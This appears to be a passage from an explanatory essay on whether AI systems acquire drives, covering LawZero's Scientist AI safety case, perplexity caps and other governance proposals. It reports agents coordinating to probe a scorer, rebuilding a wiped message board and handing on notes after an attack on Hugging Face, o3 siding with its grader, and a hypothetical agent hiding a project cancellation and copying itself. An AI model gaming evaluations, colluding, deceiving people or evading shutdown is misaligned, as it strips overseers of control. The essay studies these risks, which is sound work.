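The agents could learn some things about the scorer only through experiments that were likely to ruin the experimenter's own chances while benefiting other agents. Coordinators looked for volunteers, mainly among agents that had little computing budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried about forfeiting its chance, then decided that its prospects were close to zero anyway and that sacrifice was "rational". Another tried to put off its experiment for two hours. It wrote that its gut was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but that fairness required it to keep its word. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment withdrew its own shortly before submitting, because the risk to its task was too high.

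Eric Drexler and Maarten Boudry argue that machines have no instinct to preserve themselves. The behaviour of these agents fits that view, yet they did serious harm, so an AI can be dangerous without a survival drive. The threat of shutdown would have done little to deter these agents, because they were willing to end their own runs.

The sacrifices also fit the theory of instrumental goals, in which an agent values staying in operation only as far as it serves another goal. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. If it values another agent's success at a twentieth of its own, the experiment is worth 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 to it, more than the 0.02 it gives up, so the sacrifice is the better choice.

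But an agent that wanted reward only for its own episode would have kept the 2 per cent, so the sacrifices are evidence that the simplest form of reward-seeking is not a complete explanation. Habits from training in teams, or deference to whoever was giving out assignments, may explain them.

Ending a run also leaves the model's weights intact, and thousands of other copies go on working. Retraining the model or deleting every copy would threaten a lasting goal far more, so we can't infer from the agents' willingness to stop whether the same model would accept either.

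The project could also continue after the agents that worked on it had stopped. The agent that started the main message board later gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which then organised hundreds of other agents. A group like this can pursue a goal persistently even if each member is easy to redirect and willing to stop, because ending one run would leave the notes and the other agents in place.

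Erasing the notes was not enough either. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board in the first week of July, when it rebuilt the affected system after an outage. The people leading the response did not know the board existed. The company restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next evening agents with impossible tasks had built another board.

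## Whether general AI can be built and kept without goals of its own

Training that rewarded results helped produce the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Bengio thinks developers could build very capable AI without such rewards. Such a system would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. If he is right, people could have capability without ever combining it with drive. They would still have to keep the system free of drive once it became valuable and other people got hold of it, which may be harder than building it.

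### How Scientist AI would work

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI, the question-answering system he and his co-authors had proposed earlier that year. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. Scientist AI is meant to explain why a sociopath wrote something, whereas a language model learns to write what a sociopath would write.

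The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues starts with a world model, which generates theories of cause and effect to explain data. It weights each theory by how simple it is and how well it fits. Every extra bit (binary digit) needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. Suppose a turbine keeps failing and the only two theories are a bad bearing and salt corrosion. If the corrosion theory takes three more bits to write down, it starts with an eighth of the other's weight. If it also makes the observed failures 16 times as likely, it ends up with twice the weight. Explaining data this way should keep the model from picking up goals by imitation. When someone writes that they are afraid to die, the system has to explain the fear, and sounding afraid does not help it do that.

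An inference machine then answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. If the bearing theory gives a 10 per cent chance of another failure this winter and the corrosion theory gives 40 per cent, the answer is 30 per cent. The machine returns only this probability and can't order a new turbine, so even a hidden preference would have few ways to take effect.

Once developers fix the data and the rule for weighing theories, each question has exactly one correct probability, and the training objective scores any other answer worse. A system that said 35 per cent because it wanted a new turbine would lose points. Ordinary training on long projects, by contrast, can give systems B and C from the power-plant example identical scores. A real network only approximates the correct probabilities, so it could still have a hidden preference. Bengio and his co-authors expect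 more computing power to reduce that risk, whereas they think it makes today's systems more prone to deception.

Scientist AI also keeps no memory between queries, so it can't start a plan in one answer and continue it in the next, although any goal stored in the trained network would remain.

Finally, people can ask the AI about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or its answers affect nothing. An election forecast can sway voters, so a forecaster could in principle make its forecast come true by changing the result. If the question is about a world where nobody hears the forecast, changing the real result doesn't make the answer more accurate.

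### The safety case of 2026

In July 2026 LawZero published a formal argument that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call their system disinterested because it has no stake in the effects of its predictions. They focus on the predictor, the part that returns probabilities, and set two main requirements for its training.

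Developers must rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. Measurements, the results of running code and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something somebody said at a certain time and place. For example, the data would include a record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor then has to estimate from all the evidence whether the Earth is really accelerating upward. This lets people ask whether a claim is true, and not just what somebody would say about it.

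Developers must also make training "consequence-invariant", which means that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on results in the world, and also choosing between saved versions by checking which one forecast better after release. Later events can enter the data for the next training run, but only as ordinary records. Companies would find this rule hard to follow, because they normally keep the versions of a product that customers like.

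A guardrail, the software around the predictor, then decides which answers to release. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. Before releasing that number, the guardrail has the predictor estimate how likely the release is to cause harm, and how likely the same harm would be without it. The predictor estimates a 30 per cent chance that the release would cause harm, so the guardrail withholds the prediction.

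The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of some specified harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by their training scores and prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 1,000. If C is a million, the theorem's upper limit is 100 per cent, which rules nothing out.

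The proof takes only a few lines, but the argument depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either number directly. The authors expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could gradually damage 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. For the harm to occur, the predictor would have to wrongly call all 10,000 moments safe. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is one in 10^20,000.

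The authors call this figure illustrative. It depends heavily on an assumption of independence, which their theorem doesn't make. If one predictor in 1,000 has a general blind spot for slow emotional manipulation, that flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share would be about one in 1,000. Their appendix also allows that dangerous predictors could be far more common if the harmful errors hardly affect the training score.

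They expect C to be small because training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Researchers could refute the estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find any would not confirm it. They can't measure R by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones among the good predictors, because an untrained network almost never predicts well.

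The safety argument also needs assumptions that the theorem doesn't prove:

- Developers can reliably separate facts from claims. The authors specify what this process must achieve but provide no finished algorithm.
- The predictor learns that a statement written as a fact is about the world, even on subjects where the data contain little except people's claims.
- A perfect predictor with the same data would recognise the relevant dangers.
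- Answers that each pass the guardrail will not add up to serious harm.

Small risks could add up quickly. Suppose a harm initially has a one in 1,000 chance of happening, and the guardrail allows any answer that raises its odds by less than 10 per cent. A hundred answers that each raised the odds by 5 per cent would together bring the chance to about 12 per cent. The authors suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leave the details for later work.

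LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, limits the argument to hidden goals in the predictor itself. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor.

The safety case reports no experiments. One experiment that LawZero has published tested ordinary language models. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. Models from three families could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is in training, which would make a hidden goal harder to detect. That possibility is a reason to look for alternatives to current training, but the experiment isn't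 evidence that Scientist AI works.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* These products may not have the protection that the safety case describes. The safety case requires a predictor trained only on the rewritten data, but the short-term guardrail in the 2025 plan is an existing language model with some further training.

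### Predictions that make themselves true

LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict Brazil's result at the World Cup. He can predict a loss and then throw the game to make his prediction come true.

Asking what would happen if nobody heard the forecast removes this temptation, but it can make the answer less useful. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast. If a forecast of 5 per cent is published, depositors stay calm and the forecast is accurate. If a forecast of 90 per cent is published, it starts a run on the bank, and the chance of failure really does rise to 90 per cent. A regulator deciding what to publish needs to know about the run, but can't learn about it from an answer that assumes nobody hears the forecast.

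The 2026 design therefore lets people ask what would happen if the system released a particular number. Bengio and colleagues look for a forecast that remains correct after its release, and in the bank example both 5 and 90 per cent qualify. Software outside the predictor chooses between them by written rules, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. The chosen forecast can still determine what happens to the bank, but anyone can inspect the rules used to choose it.

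Consequence-invariance should stop the predictor from making such a choice by itself. The authors give the example of a counter that moves up or down one step at a time. The chance of an upward step is whatever the predictor announces, as long as it is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so a reward for accuracy alone would not discourage steering. The predictor could hold the counter near +10 by announcing 75 per cent whenever the counter was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above.

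Consequence-invariance rules this out because up and down are mirror images in this example, and the predictor must treat mirror-image situations alike. At zero, it must announce exactly 50 per cent. But the predictor could still hold the counter near zero, by pushing it up from below and down from above, without breaking the rule. The protection depends on how much symmetry a situation has, and the authors have not analysed how much symmetry realistic cases have.

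### Whether a hard enough search needs goals

Earlier oracle proposals were mostly about containing a system that might already have goals, while LawZero wants to train one that never acquires any.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that software with a powerful enough search process might start to act like an agent. To answer a very hard question, the software has to plan its search by deciding which approaches to try, how long to spend on each and what resources would help. Even if its only goal were to find the answer, it could then have an instrumental reason to acquire more computers.

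Bengio and colleagues respond by separating the predictor from the software that gathers its information. That software may search databases or run simulations, but the results reach the predictor only as evidence. If developers train a component to choose these steps, they should count a step as successful only if it makes predictions more accurate. This keeps the predictor out of the search, but a component that chooses actions to improve accuracy has a goal. Its safety would have to come from limits on what it can do, such as a fixed computing budget and no way to rent more. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of agents with such tools to future work.

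LawZero's *The Scientist AI* similarly divides creative work between a generator, which proposes ideas, and a neutral estimator, which judges them. A very large search could still find dangerous ideas that the estimator misjudges. If the estimator wrongly approves one dangerous idea in 100,000, it will approve about ten out of a million, even if the generator isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Planning might also develop inside the predictor during training, because it helps the predictor find answers. Bengio and his co-authors argue that a hidden planner would either show up in the system's written explanations for its answers or make errors that lower its training score. They admit that some of what a network represents may never appear in words. The score might also drop very little. If safety questions make up 1 per cent of training and the planner answers one in 1,000 of them dishonestly,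 only one training answer in 100,000 is dishonest. Bengio and his co-authors then rely on their claim that such predictors are rare, which nobody has tested.

### How a short program turns system A into an agent

Suppose somebody connects system A, the superhuman question-answerer, to a program whose goal is to finish the power plant. The program lists possible next steps and asks A how likely each is to lead to a finished plant. It carries out the best one, then starts again with the results. Halfway through, the company cancels the project. The program lists three options, and A estimates their effects honestly:

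| Next step | Chance of a finished plant | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop work | 0% | 1% |
| Ask the company to reconsider | 20% | 1% |
| Hide the cancellation from the contractors | 80% | 30% |

The program hides the cancellation because it compares the options only by how likely each is to produce a finished plant. It behaves like system C, although A has no preference among the three options. A guardrail that rejected any step with more than a 5 per cent chance of serious harm would make the program ask the company to reconsider instead. One more line of code, telling it to stop when the company cancels, would make it behave like system B.

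The goal is in the program, so its owner could replace A with a different model and the project would continue towards the same end. People with access to the program can edit the goal. But if one of the listed steps is to copy the program to a rented computer, and A predicts that this makes a finished plant more likely, the program will copy itself. The company might then be unable to edit the goal, even though A still has no goal of its own.

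Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". In this example, A is completely honest, and its honesty makes the program better at achieving its goal. A's honest answers make the program safer only if the program also queries A about harm and acts on the answer.

LawZero wants to use a predictor as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before the agent takes them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates the patch's likely benefits and harms before the agent can install it, and other, partly independent checks back up the estimate. But whoever writes the program decides whether to include the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues also think a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the largest AI companies.

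### Why companies build agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the institute now called MIRI had neglected what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. He thought a far more advanced AI could work the same way, by showing people its recommendations and letting them decide.

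In 2016, Gwern argued that agents both act and learn better than such tools. They act better partly because they don't have to wait for people. If building the power plant involves 10,000 small decisions and a person spends ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. A rival company that lets B decide avoids this delay. Agents would still have the advantage in learning even if nobody minded the delay. Scientist AI gives up the most direct way to teach a system to choose its own data and experiments, because its design forbids developers from rewarding the predictor for what its choices achieve in the world.

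By 2026 the market had mostly developed as Gwern expected. The first popular chatbots resembled Karnofsky's tools, because they answered questions and people decided what to do. Companies then connected the models to other software and trained them to act. Bengio (2025), in *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, linked rapid progress to investment in agents. He cited METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. That is more than threefold growth in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

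The spread of agents shows that customers want them and that companies can make one from a model first trained to predict text. It doesn't show that a pure predictor would be less intelligent, because nobody has built a large Scientist AI to compare. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor could in principle retain everything a language model learns, since its answers would contain enough information to predict the next word, but they haven't tested this in practice. Agents also do more harm than is first apparent, as incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face show, but some of that harm falls on companies that didn't choose to run them.

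### Whether it would stay free of goals

LawZero doesn't expect companies to give up their agents. Be Giant reports that Scientist AI's first job will be to watch other systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too risky. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that this guardrail works only if AI companies choose to use it. They would have a reason to loosen it if it raised many false alarms. If it wrongly blocked 1 per cent of an agent's harmless actions, fewer than one in 100 jobs with 500 harmless steps would finish without an interruption.

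Public funding can protect LawZero from some of this pressure. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to its work. With that money, the nonprofit can develop a predictor without having to sell agents, but it can't stop others from turning the predictor into an agent.

Anyone with a copy of the trained predictor could train it further by rewarding it for results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would bring back the pressure their design excludes. LawZero could prevent this by keeping the network on its own servers, where the guardrail could also check each answer before release. But a person running the power-plant program could ask about suppliers, permits and contractors in separate questions, none of which would reveal the goal. If LawZero blocked all such questions, the system would be useless to honest engineers. In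 their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical measures won't be enough and that governments will also need laws and international treaties.

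## Where to set a limit: on capability, autonomy or goals

A law or treaty on dangerous AI needs something measurable to limit, and the right choice depends on what makes AI dangerous. If capability alone is enough to end human control, or if it always produces drives, the rule should limit how capable AI becomes. If the danger requires both capability and drives, it may be enough to limit what capable systems do on their own or what goals they pursue. People who think AI will have drives only if somebody breeds them into it would mainly restrict AI that copies itself.

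In practice, most existing rules measure capability or something that stands in for it.

### Company frameworks and limits on computing

Several AI companies have specified in advance, in published safety frameworks, which abilities would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. One example, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, a developer can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 10 per cent succeed alone and 40 per cent succeed with the model, the model has made a large difference. The test doesn't need to measure what the model wants, because in this case the danger comes from the person asking for help.

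Rules of this kind take effect only if a model reaches a stated level of capability, so people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on them. The rules also depend on accurate tests. In a call for research proposals, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy judged that capability tests were not on track to fill the role governments and companies expected of them.

Lawmakers have often used computing power instead, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws mostly assume companies will make AI more capable by pretraining ever larger models, although companies were already turning to other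 methods.

That warning has held up well. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. These models would have fallen below California's threshold, even though they included some of the most capable in the world at the time.

### A limit based on prediction

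In November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for measuring capability more directly and limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke it.

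The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) over a text it was not trained on, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

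OpenAI measures this on its own unpublished code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Small differences add up over a long text. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 makes a typical passage of 100 tokens about ten billion times more probable under the model, since e^23 is roughly 10^10. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

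An advantage of limiting perplexity instead of the number of operations is that the limit doesn't loosen when training becomes more efficient. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing, a limit on computing becomes ten times looser.

### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published the company's loss figures, but listed three drawbacks.

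A limit on loss would miss whatever a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of the progress made in that period.

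Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open models that reason before answering, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent). If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold. Companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into the methods that remained legal, which would make the slowdown smaller.

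Kaplan also objects that companies could raise a model's measured perplexity without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a crude example: a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. A company could also do this more subtly. If a model with a loss of 0.76 gave one symbol a billionth of the probability it should, and that symbol made up 1 per cent of the test, the loss would rise by 0.01 × ln(10^9), or about 0.21, nearly to GPT-3.5's score. Auditors who could read the training code would probably notice a trick like this. They could also train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability came back. They would have a harder time with a company that had a plausible reason for changing its training data.

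Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Each company now tests on its own code, so the published numbers can't be compared directly, but Larsen and his co-authors think an outside body could fairly easily build one test for all of them.

The third drawback is the most relevant to drives. Kaplan expects companies to do more reinforcement learning if a rule limits only pretraining. In his post, quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he warns that this "may be a more dangerous path".

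### Why a cap on prediction could favour systems that pursue goals

According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, reinforcement learning has dramatically improved models' reasoning and their ability to pursue objectives as agents. A company that could no longer improve its predictor would still have customers and rivals, so it would have strong reason to invest in this stage of training. During the same stage, later versions of o3 increasingly sided with their grader.

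More of this training also means more opportunities for mistakes. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company thinks faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If 1 per cent of 5,000 environments reward cheating, 50 environments teach the model to cheat. If a company rushed to double the number of environments, the share of faulty ones would probably rise.

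A cap on prediction would most restrict systems meant to have no goals. If LawZero's Scientist AI became as good a predictor as its designers hope, it could exceed the cap, while a less knowledgeable agent trained on results stayed legal.

The argument has limits, though, because danger depends on ability as well as goals, and an agent that understands the world less well is also worse at escaping. In the earlier picture of danger as a product of three numbers, if a cap halved a system's intelligence while extra training doubled its goal-directedness, the product would stay the same. Nobody knows the real ratio between these two changes. Pretraining also gives models some goals, which they pick up from the people they imitate. Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea, and proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

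Kaplan's objection is therefore a good reason not to cap prediction alone. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's worries but think even the simple cap would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party enforced it. They are more concerned about progress that builds up unused. If researchers kept discovering better pretraining methods during a year-long cap, a company that broke the rule, or a thief who stole the methods, could make much of a year's progress very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit the research as well as the training runs.

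### Limits on autonomy and long-term planning

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the greatest risk comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would therefore make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that are strong in all three, and treat systems that are clearly weak, narrow or passive more lightly. Licensing requirements would also become stricter as a system combined more of these properties. Companies would then have a financial reason to build self-driving cars that can only drive, or systems that answer questions but can't act.

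His outright ban, however, is based on computing. He would prohibit training runs above 10^27 operations and limit how fast a finished system could run. Such limits are attractive because inspectors can count chips, whereas they would argue about what counts as autonomy. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that amount, so the training limit, which looked strict in early 2025, would not have applied to them.

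Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell made a more targeted proposal in *Science* in 2024. They proposed that governments should prohibit anyone from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should control the resources needed to build them. These agents are designed to choose the plan that best serves a goal over a long period.

They chose a ban because they doubted that testing could work. A capable planner may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Testers could avoid this by giving it a real opportunity to take control, but that would make the test as dangerous as the takeover it is meant to prevent. The proposed ban is instead based on how developers built the system and how capable it is likely to be, so nobody has to discover what it secretly wants.

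A drawback of the ban is that it also covers obedient agents. In 2024 such agents hardly existed, so banning them would have meant giving up little. By late 2026 companies were selling agents that finish a day's work alone, and a government that adopted the proposal would have to say whether a day counts as long-term. Companies might try to evade any time limit. If the law allowed 24 hours, a company could run a new agent each morning and have it read the previous one's notes, much as the agents in the Hugging Face incident handed on their work. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply to the whole project, including the software and the notes, rather than to each run of the model.

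### Rules about what a system tends to do

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule about drives. It tells developers to consider a model's propensities alongside its capabilities and affordances when they look for sources of risk. The listed propensities include resisting changes to the model's goals, seeking power and colluding with other AI systems.

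The code doesn't treat capabilities and propensities equally, however. Developers who follow it must define levels of risk that would trigger further action, and they must define these in terms of capabilities. Including propensities is optional. A company could therefore comply while treating resistance to correction as something to study rather than a reason to stop.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included two levels of "instrumental reasoning", both of which measure ability. The September 2025 version still had them, as part of what the company called an exploratory approach. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company can no longer rule out its undermining human control without extra safeguards. At the second level, automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning is no longer enough.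 Because the levels measure ability, a model could reach the second without any inclination to undermine anyone.

This is a sensible choice, because if a company waits for proof of bad intentions, the model may already be good at hiding them. But it means that even the rules that come closest to addressing drive mostly depend on capability.

### Three rules and four systems

Suppose a country applied one simple rule to the four systems from the power-plant example. A answers questions, B acts obediently, C acts and has a drive, and D is a weak version of C.

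| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Capability:* no system that outdoes experts at most cognitive work | Bars | Bars | Bars | Allows |
| *Autonomy:* no system that acts for more than a day without a person's approval | Allows | Bars | Bars | Bars |
| *Goals:* no system that keeps pursuing a goal after people withdraw it | Allows | Allows | Bars, if anyone can tell | Bars |

Only the capability rule would stop A from helping a poisoner, although the autonomy rule would also stop B from helping a dictator. The country would lose the most under the capability rule, because it would give up the medicines and designs that A could have produced. The rule would also not cover D, which matters if D can copy itself with small changes and improve through selection.

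The autonomy rule bars C without requiring anyone to determine C's goals. It allows A, but a short program can turn A into an agent, so inspectors would have to monitor A's customers as well as its developer. Someone who only wants dangerous advice could still get it.

In theory, the goals rule is the most attractive because it keeps both useful systems. But it does nothing about people who misuse them, and it is much harder to enforce against C than it appears in the table. D fails the first time somebody cancels a job, while C might obey every cancellation until disobeying would work. An inspector relying on the rule would tend to catch weak systems and approve strong ones, and developers who rebuilt whatever failed could end up selecting for the ability to pass inspection.

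Combining the first two rules, as Cohen and his co-authors do, would bar B and C and allow A and D. The country would lose one useful system instead of two, and it would not have to determine whether a system has a drive. The combined rule therefore best suits people who believe the danger lies in capability joined to agency. People who fear capability by itself would object that the rule still allows A to be sold.

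### Testing for ability and testing for drive

Developers can test whether a model has an ability by asking it to perform the task. Designing a working pathogen even once shows that it can. Failure is less informative, since the testers may have asked badly or the model may have held back, but further training and better questions can reduce that uncertainty.

Testers would learn most about an agent's drive from seeing it refuse to stop, but they may never see that happen. Suppose a company cancels 100 jobs as a test and the agent stops every time. If the agent behaves the same way at work, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that it would ignore fewer than 3 per cent of cancellations. A firm that cancels 1,000 jobs a year could still face up to 30 refusals, and showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take around 3,000 tests without a refusal. If the agent can recognise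 a test, even 3,000 prove very little, because they only measure how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

The false-belief experiments on o3 and the search for representations of a grader inside the network don't depend on fooling the model during a test. Both are better suited to finding a suspected goal than to proving that a model has none. A regulator could use them to show that a model should not be on the market, but not yet to certify that a model is safe.

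### Which warnings would come early enough

A law needs a definite number even if the danger rises gradually, as with speed limits. With AI, nobody knows how the danger changes on either side of that number. Training loss falls fairly smoothly, but abilities appear at points that researchers have not been able to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody on Earth had forecast which abilities would appear at which loss.

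A limit on capability should be set some way short of the level people fear, because models may already be close to it. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing new mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in a range that starts only 0.06 below that. We can't tell from this gap how soon those abilities will arrive, since each further reduction may be harder to achieve, but Pachocki thinks a rush of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) also quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

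Open disobedience is a useful warning while a system is still weak, but it comes late if the system is already strong. That is a reason to test early versions of a model during training, when it may already have a drive but may not yet have the skill to hide it. It is also a reason to publish failures that do no lasting harm. According to The Rupture Brief, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. To judge whether the problem was getting worse, outsiders would also need to know how many tests the company ran, how capable the agents were and how quickly people regained control each time.

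Other warning signs can be detected without knowing what a system wants. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power. An agent would have to open accounts and rent computers before it could operate this way, and banks and cloud companies could look for this activity while the agent was still obeying every order. In the power-plant example, C passed the point of no return this way, months before it refused anything.

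Companies could also hold unannounced drills in which staff try to stop a working agent, find every copy and account it has created, and carry on its work without it. If a drill took an hour one year and a week the next, people would be losing the ability to recover, whether because the agent had a drive or only because the business had forgotten how to manage without it.
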